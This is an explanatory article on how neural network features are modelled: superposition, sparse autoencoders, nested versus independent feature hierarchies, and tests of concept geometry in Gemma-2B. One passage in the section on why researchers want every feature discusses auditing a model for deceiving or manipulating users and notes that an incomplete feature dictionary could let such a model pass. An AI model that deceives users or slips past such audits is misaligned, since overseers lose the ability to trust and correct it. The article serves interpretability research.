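# Nested Hierarchies or Independent Directions: How Neural Network Features Are Modelled, and What Each Model Implies for Finding Them

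## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) or image patch. An activation usually has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled entries. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside such networks, and one of its main projects is to break activations down into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Candidate features include "is written in French" and "mentions a dog".

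Features can be nested or independent. For example, a photograph can show an animal, a mammal or a dog. Because every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, only four combinations of these features can occur: none of the three, animal alone, animal and mammal, or all three. Being in French, concerning music and containing a date, however, are unrelated properties of a text. All eight combinations can occur, and knowing one property helps little in predicting the others. Most methods for finding features treat all features as independent. A growing number of researchers argue that many features are nested, and that a method that ignores the nesting produces a distorted list of features.

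### Concepts as directions

The idea that a network writes each concept along its own direction goes back to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes out close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a fixed arrow that one could add or take away. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, stated the general idea as the linear representation hypothesis. It has two parts: activations decompose into features that a person can understand separately, and each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present, and so on for the others, the activation is

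h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input, and only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues gave an engineering reason to expect this linearity. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a property in one step if the property lies along a direction.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated two claims that the wording of the 2022 paper, which he co-wrote, had conflated. The first is that each feature occupies a single line. The second is that features add and scale, so two features present together produce the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature produces a longer vector. Olah considered the second property more fundamental, and it allows for features that need more than one dimension. Neither claim determines the angle between the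 directions of related features. The direction for "dog" could be perpendicular to the direction for "animal" or partly aligned with it, and the activation would still be a sum of directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest way to store features would be one per neuron, that is, one per entry of the activation. Researchers have found such neurons, including curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues had already proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. In superposition, the network stores more features than the activation has dimensions by letting the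 features' directions overlap slightly.

Three features can fit into two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact arithmetic for any three features. The features can be drawn as three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a sheet of paper, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is the first arrow. Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the activation extends along it. The first feature reads 1, and each of the other two reads −½. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the exact readout of 1, 0,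 0.

This arrangement works only if the features seldom appear together. When the first two are both present at strength 1, each is read out as ½. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. That loss hardly matters for three rare, unrelated properties, but it would make the arrangement useless for animal, mammal and dog, because every picture of a dog contains all three.

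A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a model learns such arrangements through training alone. Their toy model compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions, then reconstructs the list using the same directions followed by a ReLU. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. One experiment used five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the trained model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU,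 models of this type never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Each artificial feature in this experiment switched on independently of the others, and Elhage and colleagues listed the effect of dependent features among their open questions. In less uniform versions of the model, they did observe that features that occur together are often at right angles to one another, which avoids the cancellation described above. They thought superposition itself would probably also occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry.

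### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to work out its feature directions from the activations alone. They must recover a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of numbers, which is feasible because few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to do this, and Bricken and colleagues set out what became the standard design.

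An SAE handles one activation h at a time. First the encoder computes a score for each of the SAE's units, the latents, and sets negative scores to zero. The result, z, is usually much longer than h, and most of its entries should be zero. Then the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c),  ĥ = b + Dz

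Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. The hope is that each column matches a feature direction of the network and that each latent fires when its feature is present. Training adjusts the weights and offsets over a very large number of activations so as to make this loss small:

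loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activity of the SAE's latents, and λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, an SAE with enough latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

The penalty also makes latents systematically too small. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 should take the value t, the loss is smallest when it is t − λ/2. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A variant fixes only the average number kept per activation across a batch, so an activation containing more features can use more latents.

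Researchers usually report an SAE's L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 when reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation. A higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, so there is a trade-off between sparsity and explained variance.

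Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Later dictionaries are much larger. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and another with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are ever active.

Neither L0 nor explained variance measures whether the latents match the network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing feature recovery from reconstruction. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. Researchers can't run the same check on a real network because they don't know its true features.

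The loss also has no term for how latents relate to one another, and shuffling the order of the dictionary doesn't change the loss. In that sense the standard SAE is flat, with no place to record that "dog" belongs under "mammal".

The usual supervised comparison is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations labelled for one property, such as French or not French, and fits a single direction and a threshold that predict the label from the activation.

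### Why some researchers want every feature

Many uses of features require only a few good ones. Bricken and colleagues mention tracing a feature's contribution to a particular output, watching for a specific feature while the network runs, and changing the network's behaviour by editing feature values.

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They saw enumerating all of a model's features as a promising way to get them, because a claim that something never happens has to cover everything in the network. Suppose an auditor checks a list of ten million features, finds none that concerns deceiving the user, and passes the model. If the model has such a feature but the list lacks it, the audit gives the same result as it would for a harmless model. A linear probe does not solve this problem, because someone must first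 think of the property to probe for, and Elhage and colleagues also hoped to catch problems that nobody had thought to look for.

Existing dictionaries are probably far from complete. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Olah described a dictionary of 13 million latents that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. The estimate is rough, but even a large error would leave the dictionary incomplete. When concepts are nested, a latent for a parent concept can also fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a dictionary may contain an "animal" latent that does not activate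 for a dog.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

SAEs have since become a common tool, though researchers disagree about how useful they are. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the interpretability methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools for assessing the model's alignment. The same assessment used a newer method that does not use a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description.

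When a researcher already knows which property to look for, simpler methods compete strongly with SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe for prediction, and with directions taken straight from the activations for controlling output. They cite a test that steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen output language, where a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and an SAE direction scored 42.3. The two directions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable vocabulary of features helps with discovery or serves many questions at once. Shi and colleagues warn that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an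 SAE has found anything the network learned.

A more radical objection came from the interpretability company Goodfire in autumn 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. He blamed architectural faults and weak tools for making the neurons look incoherent, and said that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, researchers could often study neurons directly, without a dictionary. Cammarata offers his view as a working hypothesis, and it would not resolve the question of nesting, because a neuron for "animal" and a neuron for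 "dog" would still have to fire together on every dog.

Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are much more favourable to SAEs. They assume that a network has atomic features and derive that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent in the training data. They tested this prediction with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Many features in the small dictionaries reappeared in all the larger ones, contrary to the common view that latents split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Sufficiently large dictionaries recovered both parent and child features. If this held for networks in general, a flat SAE could handle nested features just by being large enough.

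## What "independent" and "nested" each mean

Whether a flat SAE can handle nested features depends on what "nested" means, and researchers use both "nested" and "independent" in several senses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify linear tools such as probes and SAEs, and researchers seldom state such assumptions exactly. Those who build artificial data have to be more precise, because they need a rule that produces every activation.

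### Two recipes for an activation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial data for testing SAEs, gives a recipe for each model. Both end with the same sum of feature directions as before, but they differ in how they choose the coefficients x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the strengths of the features.

In the independent-directions model, each feature has its own firing probability, and the generator turns it on or off independently of the others. If the feature is off, its coefficient is zero. If it is on, its coefficient is drawn from a bell curve, with negative draws set to zero. The directions are random vectors of length 1, which are nearly orthogonal when the space has many dimensions.

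The nested-hierarchy model makes the same draws and then applies one more rule to every child feature:

x_child stays as drawn if x_parent > 0; otherwise x_child = 0

Suppose "animal" fires on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%. If the generator tossed a 5% coin for "dog" and then applied the rule, "dog" would fire on only 1.25% of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by dividing the child's probability by the parent's, so the coin for "dog" comes up heads 20% of the time. Each feature then has the same overall rate in both models, but the combinations differ:

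| Model | Neither | Animal only | Dog only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71.25% | 23.75% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Nested | 75% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The benchmark can also multiply the child's coefficient by the parent's coefficient, relative to the parent's average. "Golden retriever" is then strong when "dog" is strong, so the parent affects both whether the child fires and how strongly.

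### Three meanings of "independent"

The coin tosses make features statistically independent, which means the probability that two fire together is the product of their separate probabilities. In the table, those probabilities are 25% and 5%, so the probability that both features fire is 1.25%.

"Independent" can also describe the angles between directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the linear representation hypothesis by three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, only a few coefficients are nonzero at once, and the cosine between any two directions has an absolute value of at most ε, a small number. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.) This definition limits how many features can fire together, but not which ones.

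Finally, "independent" can mean that someone could change one concept without changing the other. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values corresponds to a well-defined output. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not, because the output can't be in both French and Russian at once.

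Features can have some of these properties without the others. In the pentagon from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the five features are statistically independent, because a separate random draw determines whether each one is active. They are also separable, but their directions are not close to orthogonal. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81.

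The reverse happens in an experiment in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which placed four features at exact right angles in a 50-dimensional space. In one version, all four fired independently. In the other, one feature fired only when a particular other feature did, so those two were neither statistically independent nor separable, although their directions were still orthogonal.

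Concepts can also be separable but correlated. Park, Choe and Veitch give the example of a body of text in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A writer could still produce French text about women, so the concepts remain separable even though knowing the language helps predict the gender. The researchers therefore assume statistical independence only for words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, not for words as they occur in ordinary text.

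Separable concepts need not be orthogonal either, at least by the ordinary measure of angle. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that training does not fix the angles between the vectors in a language model's output layer. A linear transformation can stretch or skew the word vectors without changing any prediction, as long as a compensating transformation is applied to the context vectors. For example, a transformation that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the cosine between the two from 0 to 0.71. The three researchers therefore looked for a measure of angle that would make separable concepts orthogonal.

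If two features fire independently, and each is sometimes on and sometimes off, then all four combinations of on and off occur, so each feature can vary without the other.

### Three meanings of "nested"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines nesting using sets of words. Each attribute has a set containing the words with that attribute, and "dog" is nested in "mammal" if every word in the "dog" set is also in the "mammal" set. The paper takes these sets from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

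Chanin and colleagues instead define nesting by when features fire. One feature is the parent of another if it fires every time the other does. The extra rule in the nested-hierarchy model enforces this property.

The geometric definition concerns vectors. The child's vector equals the parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent:

(child − parent) · parent = 0

Park, Choe and colleagues derive this equation from the vocabulary definition, under assumptions about a language model's output layer. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses the equation as a design principle for image concepts.

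Word sets can be nested even when the firing of features isn't, because word sets describe a language rather than a network. Every poodle is an animal, but a classifier trained only to tell dog breeds apart might have a feature for poodles and none for animals. Word sets also ignore context. "Seal" is in the set of animal words even in a sentence about an envelope, where we wouldn't expect an "animal" feature to fire.

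One latent can fire only when another does, even if their meanings are unrelated. Researchers often look for parents among SAE latents by computing coverage, the share of a latent's firings during which the candidate parent also fires, and they accept pairs above some threshold. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that spurious parents can pass this test. One latent responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so it had perfect coverage of a latent for political parties. Another latent had no discernible meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, and many specific latents fired only when it did. Coverage can also be high by chance, since a latent that fires on 95% of tokens will cover about 95% of the firings of any unrelated latent.

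Cao and colleagues add a geometric condition to rule out such pairs. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, and treat the probe's direction as the child's true concept. They take the dot product of that direction with the child's decoder direction and with the parent's, and use the smaller as the score. The latent for political parties scored much lower than two latents for specific kinds of time expression.

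The geometric equation can also hold for unrelated features. If one vector may have any length, then any two directions less than 90 degrees apart can be made to satisfy it. In the pentagon, for example, a vector 3.24 times as long as its neighbour equals the neighbour plus an orthogonal refinement, although the two features fire independently. The equation is therefore informative only if something else determines the lengths. Park and colleagues stress that their results need vectors with definite lengths as well as directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of their work, argues that the orthogonality they report also appears in settings where it should not.

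Feature vectors can be arranged in a hierarchy even when no parent feature controls whether its children fire. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) constructs each child as a shared parent vector plus its own orthogonal refinement, but each child fires independently at random. If "apple", "banana" and "pear" all fire, the activation contains the "fruit" vector three times. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's setup, "fruit" would have its own single coefficient and could fire without any of the three.

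### The angles within a small family

Take a parent vector p of length 1 and several refinements, also of length 1 and at right angles to p. Each child vector is p plus one refinement. By Pythagoras, a child has length √2, and its dot product with the parent is 1, so

cosine(child, parent) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

which is an angle of 45 degrees. The cosine between two siblings depends on the angle between their refinements:

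cosine(sibling 1, sibling 2) = (1 + r₁·r₂)/2

If the refinements are orthogonal, r₁·r₂ is 0 and the siblings have a cosine of 0.5. The refinements might instead be spread as evenly as possible around zero, forming a regular simplex. With four children, the refinements then point to the corners of a tetrahedron, each pair has a dot product of −⅓, and the siblings have a cosine of 0.33. The cosine is 0.25 for three children and 0 for two, whose refinements are exact opposites. It approaches 0.5 as the number of children grows.

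In a simplex the refinements add up to zero, so the average of the children is exactly the parent. If the refinements are orthogonal instead, the average of four children is the parent plus a leftover vector of length 0.5. How a researcher estimates the parent therefore matters, because computing each parent as the average of its children, as Nguyen and colleagues do, forces the refinements to add up to zero.

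The cosines also depend on how long the refinements are. If they are α times as long as the parent, the cosine between child and parent is 1/√(1 + α²). This is 0.89 at α = 0.5 and 0.45 at α = 2, and it falls below 0.1 only when the refinements are more than about ten times as long as the parent. So a list of complete concept vectors breaks the near-orthogonality condition unless the parent contributes very little to its children.

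### The same tree as a flat dictionary

The list does not have to contain complete concept vectors. Nguyen and colleagues build a dictionary whose entries are the differences between each concept and its parent. The vector for "cat" is then a sum along the path from the top of the tree:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any vectors. In this way, we can rewrite any tree of concept vectors as a flat dictionary whose entries are the topmost parents and all the refinements.

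In the numerical example, the original list is p, p + r₁, p + r₂ and so on, with cosines of 0.71 and 0.5. The rewritten list is p, r₁, r₂ and so on. If the refinements are orthogonal, every pair in the new list has a cosine of 0. Both lists reconstruct the same activations perfectly. If a tree has more entries than the space has dimensions, some refinements have to overlap slightly, as in ordinary superposition.

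The firing is still dependent after the rewriting, because the refinement r₁ has a nonzero coefficient only when p does. The possible combinations of p and r₁ therefore match the nested row for "animal" and "dog". SynthSAEBench and the four-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues both represent hierarchy this way, with directions that are orthogonal or nearly so and nesting only in the firing. The child's direction in their setups is what Nguyen and colleagues would call a refinement, so two papers can describe the same activations and still disagree about whether a child is orthogonal to its parent.

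Much of the dispute between the two models therefore concerns which features fire together and which vectors a dictionary should list, rather than angles. An activation for "dog" uses one entry if the dictionary contains complete concepts, two if it contains p and r₁, and three if "mammal" is a separate level. Complete concepts are therefore sparser, but Nguyen and colleagues avoid them partly because the sparsest explanation of a cat picture would then be just "cat", without "mammal" or "animal".

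Siblings are easier to tell apart by their refinements than by their complete vectors. Let "dog" be p + r₁ and "cat" be p + r₂, where p, r₁ and r₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The dot product with the complete "dog" vector is 2 for a dog and 1 for a cat, while the dot product with r₁ is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. But r₁ alone represents whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals, which may be harder to recognise and label than "dog".

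*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a compromise in which each parent feature has one direction and a small subspace that contains all its children as points. This suits children that form a simplex, because four of them occupy only three dimensions and four separate directions would be partly redundant.

Costa and colleagues propose a condition for hierarchies, conditional orthogonality, which also makes more sense for refinements than for complete concepts. It requires concepts at different levels to be exactly orthogonal but doesn't limit overlap within a level. The vectors p and r₁ meet this condition, but the complete vectors for "animal" and "dog" don't, because their cosine is 0.71. The condition applies even to concepts in unrelated branches, so the levels have to split the available dimensions between them.

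### Hard cases

A feature can have two parents. Every lapdog is both a pet and a mammal, but neither category contains the other, since a pet goldfish is not a mammal and a whale is not a pet. The firing definition covers this case, because "lapdog" fires only if both "pet" and "mammal" do. A tree cannot represent it, because each child in a tree has only one parent.

Suppose "pet" is a + s and "mammal" is a + t, where a is the "animal" vector, s and t are refinements, and all three are orthogonal. Adding these two parents to get "lapdog" would include a twice, and the result would not satisfy the geometric equation for either parent. The vector a + s + t + u, where u is whatever is specific to lapdogs, satisfies it for both. But "lapdog" then has two refinements, t + u relative to "pet" and s + u relative to "mammal". The flat list of a, s, t and u avoids this ambiguity.

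Many WordNet concepts have more than one parent. Nguyen and colleagues handle them by choosing one path through the hierarchy and counting any valid path as correct. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, replaces the tree with a lattice, in which a concept can have any number of parents, and defines each concept by its set of attributes. "Bird" might consist of flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" adds hunting. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where the activation exceeds the threshold along every one of its attributes' directions. Combining the attributes of "pet" and "mammal" gives the concept of a mammal kept as a pet, which lies below both in the lattice.

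Sibling features can be mutually exclusive. A single animal can't be both a dog and a cat, so these features are not independent, but neither implies the other, so they are not nested either. The nested-hierarchy model doesn't produce this exclusion. Suppose "dog" and "cat" each fire on 5% of inputs, each requires "animal", which fires on 25%, and they are independent of each other when "animal" fires. They then fire together on 25% × 20% × 20% = 1% of inputs, four times the 0.25% expected if they had no shared parent and were fully independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore need a separate rule. When several exclusive siblings would fire, the generator keeps one at random and sets the rest to zero. Whether this is realistic depends on what an activation covers, since one photograph can show both a dog and a cat, but a small patch of it usually shows only one of them.

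Some attributes, such as colour and shape or language and gender, can vary independently of each other. A tree has to put one of them first. With ten colours and ten shapes, a tree with colour at the top has 10 colour nodes and 100 nodes below them for red squares, blue squares and so on. A flat list needs only 20 features, including one for "square" where the tree has ten. The flat model is better here, although the ten colours are still mutually exclusive if each object has only one.

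"Red square" has two parents, "red" and "square". A reasonable test of whether it is also a feature is whether its activation contains anything beyond the sum of the "red" and "square" vectors. If it has an additional component, like u for lapdogs, it deserves its own dictionary entry. Otherwise, the entry would be redundant. This test fits the intuition of Elhage and colleagues that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" is only a mixture.

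**Correlation without nesting.** Texts that mention beaches often mention sunshine, but either can appear without the other. If each occurs in 10% of texts and both occur together in 5.5%, their correlation coefficient is 0.5. For "animal" and "dog" in the nested row of the table, the coefficient is only 0.4, because most animals are not dogs. A strong correlation is therefore not evidence of nesting. Nesting leaves an empty cell in the table, because every dog is an animal. In real data that cell is seldom exactly empty, so a researcher has to decide how many exceptions to tolerate.

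Chanin and Garriga-Alonso control correlation separately from hierarchy. They draw one random number per feature from a joint normal distribution, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its firing rate. If the numbers are uncorrelated, this is equivalent to tossing a separate coin for each feature. Their standard data set has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees and 5,504 belong to none. It also includes correlations between features.

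A method that mistakes correlation for nesting can miss occurrences of a feature. If it treated "sunshine" as the parent of "beach" and allowed "beach" to fire only when "sunshine" also fires, it would miss 45% of the texts that mention beaches.

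## Parent and child concepts in the output vocabulary of language models

In the geometric definition of nesting, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles. This definition comes from a theorem about how language models choose words, which Park and colleagues proved and tested on Gemma-2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters. Critics replied that the same pattern appears for meaningless categories. This was largely true of the first version of the experiments, but later controls answer part of the objection.

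### What a concept vector should do

At its final layer, a language model holds a context vector ℓ for the text so far. It also has a fixed output vector g(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)). For two candidate words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

log(P(y₁)/P(y₀)) = ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The left side is the log-odds of the two words. Adding a vector v to ℓ changes the log-odds by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text was.

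Park and colleagues first specify that adding a vector for "animal" to the context should raise the odds of animal words against all other words. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "trout", because both are animals. It also should not change concepts that can vary separately, such as the language of the text.

These requirements constrain the dot product of each word's output vector with the concept's direction, v. If the odds between "dog" and "trout" stay the same, both words have the same dot product with v, and so does every other animal word. By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a single value, which must be lower. Moving the origin makes that lower value zero. The unit vector for "animal" then has the same dot product, b, with every animal word and 0 with every other word.

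The number b also gives the concept vector a definite length, which the geometric equation requires. Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" as its direction multiplied by b.

### Why the refinement is at right angles to the parent

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, "dog", "trout" and "rock". "Mammal" covers "dog", and "animal" covers "dog" and "trout". Let "rock" be at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "trout" at (0, 1).

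The vector for "mammal" must have a dot product of zero with "trout", so it lies along (1, 0). Its dot product with "dog" is 1, so its length is 1 and the vector is (1, 0). The vector for "animal" must have equal dot products with "dog" and "trout", so it lies along (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with both words is 0.71, and multiplying the direction by that length gives (½, ½). The refinement is

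mammal − animal = (½, −½)

and its dot product with "animal" is ¼ − ¼ = 0, as the theorem requires.

However, the result depends on the coordinates, which training does not fix. A model that makes exactly the same predictions could have "dog" at (1, 1), "trout" at (1, 0) and "rock" still at (0, 0). In that model, "mammal" is (0, 1), "animal" is (1, 0), and the refinement is (−1, 1). The dot product of the refinement and "animal" is −1, so they are no longer perpendicular.

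In the first set of coordinates, the refinement (½, −½) is parallel to the word difference "dog" minus "trout", which is (1, −1). In the second, the refinement (−1, 1) is not parallel to the word difference (0, 1). The theorem requires coordinates in which the vector that changes a concept in the context is parallel to the matching difference between output vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch derived this parallelism from their requirement that separable concepts be orthogonal, and called the resulting measure of angle the causal inner product.

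Given this premise, the "animal" vector must be orthogonal to the refinement. Adding "animal" must not change the odds between mammals and other animals, so its vector is orthogonal to the word difference for that contrast, and the refinement is parallel to that word difference.

It also follows, by the Pythagorean theorem, that each refinement along a chain such as animal, mammal, dog is orthogonal to the next. A contrast between two parents, such as plant and animal, is also orthogonal to a contrast between two children, such as mammal and reptile.

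Park and colleagues derive a separate result for mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish". If the model can give them any combination of probabilities, their vectors form a simplex, which for three categories is a triangle. If the vectors lay on one line, no added vector on that line could raise the probability of "fish" without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". The simplex doesn't have to be regular, so any three vectors not on one line form one.

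### Whitening and the estimator

In a real model, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Park and colleagues approximate them by whitening the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−½) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Here γ(y) is the model's original output vector for y, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of those vectors over the vocabulary. The formula shifts the vectors so that their average is at the origin, then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. For example, if the vectors vary three times as much from left to right as from top to bottom, whitening shrinks the horizontal coordinate to a third relative to the vertical one. The justification is the assumption that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary.

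The results depend heavily on this step. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without rescaling them, parents were no longer orthogonal to refinements. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports a related test, in which its hierarchical autoencoder found no coherent features in unwhitened output vectors.

Park and colleagues next estimate a vector for each category from a list of its words. They use linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the words' whitened vectors lie far from the origin but close to one another. The category's vector points in this direction, and its length is the words' average position along it. When a category's words vary equally in all directions, the result is the same as the simplest choice, the plain average of their whitened vectors.

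A direction fitted to a few words in a high-dimensional space can be meaningless. Gemma-2B's output vectors have 2,048 dimensions, far more than the number of words in most categories. If a category has 100 words with linearly independent vectors, some direction has a dot product of exactly 1 with all of them, even if the words were chosen at random. A fair test therefore needs words that were not used to estimate the direction.

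### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far the output vectors of the remaining 30% extended along it. On their scale, the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, the researchers shuffled the output vectors across the vocabulary, and the held-out words dropped to about 0.

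This is strong evidence that the words in a category have something in common. Overfitting can't explain it, and neither can whitening, because the shuffled vectors were whitened too. When Park and colleagues used plain averages instead of their estimator, the held-out words scattered more widely. They also found such vectors for most verb categories and for most noun categories in another model, LLaMA-3-8B.

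They then tested whether adding a contrast between two parents affects the contrast between two children. The table gives the mean change in log-odds over all word pairs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast between children | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
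| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change for mammals against reptiles is close to zero, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly change by a factor of three or more in either direction.

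The table is also weaker evidence than the held-out test. Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including the ones they then used to measure the effect. The estimation method selects directions that separate a category from the rest of the vocabulary while keeping its members close together, which makes both a large change between parents and a small average change between children more likely.

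Stable log-odds do not guarantee stable probabilities either. "Dog" and "cat" could keep even odds while both fall from 40% to 1% because an unrelated word has taken most of the probability. Park, Nief and colleagues later observed a problem of this kind in Gemma-3-4B, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). They took a text ending in "to build and" and added a vector meant to change verbs to the third person, such as "maintain" to "maintains". Along the way, a large share of the probability shifted to the unrelated word "to". They concluded that a flat geometry, in which one adds vectors, cannot capture all the semantic structure.

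### The objection from high dimensions

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and others, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, called the orthogonality and simplex results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on invented categories, each of about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories produced much the same pictures of right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also produced much the same pictures when the output vectors were random ones from an untrained model.

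They also tested emotions, and found that words for joy appeared orthogonal to words for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This part of the objection is weak, because the two can be orthogonal if both contain a vector for emotion in general. Suppose "joy" and "sadness" each add a refinement to that parent vector. If the two refinements are opposite and each is as long as the parent vector, the resulting vectors are at right angles.

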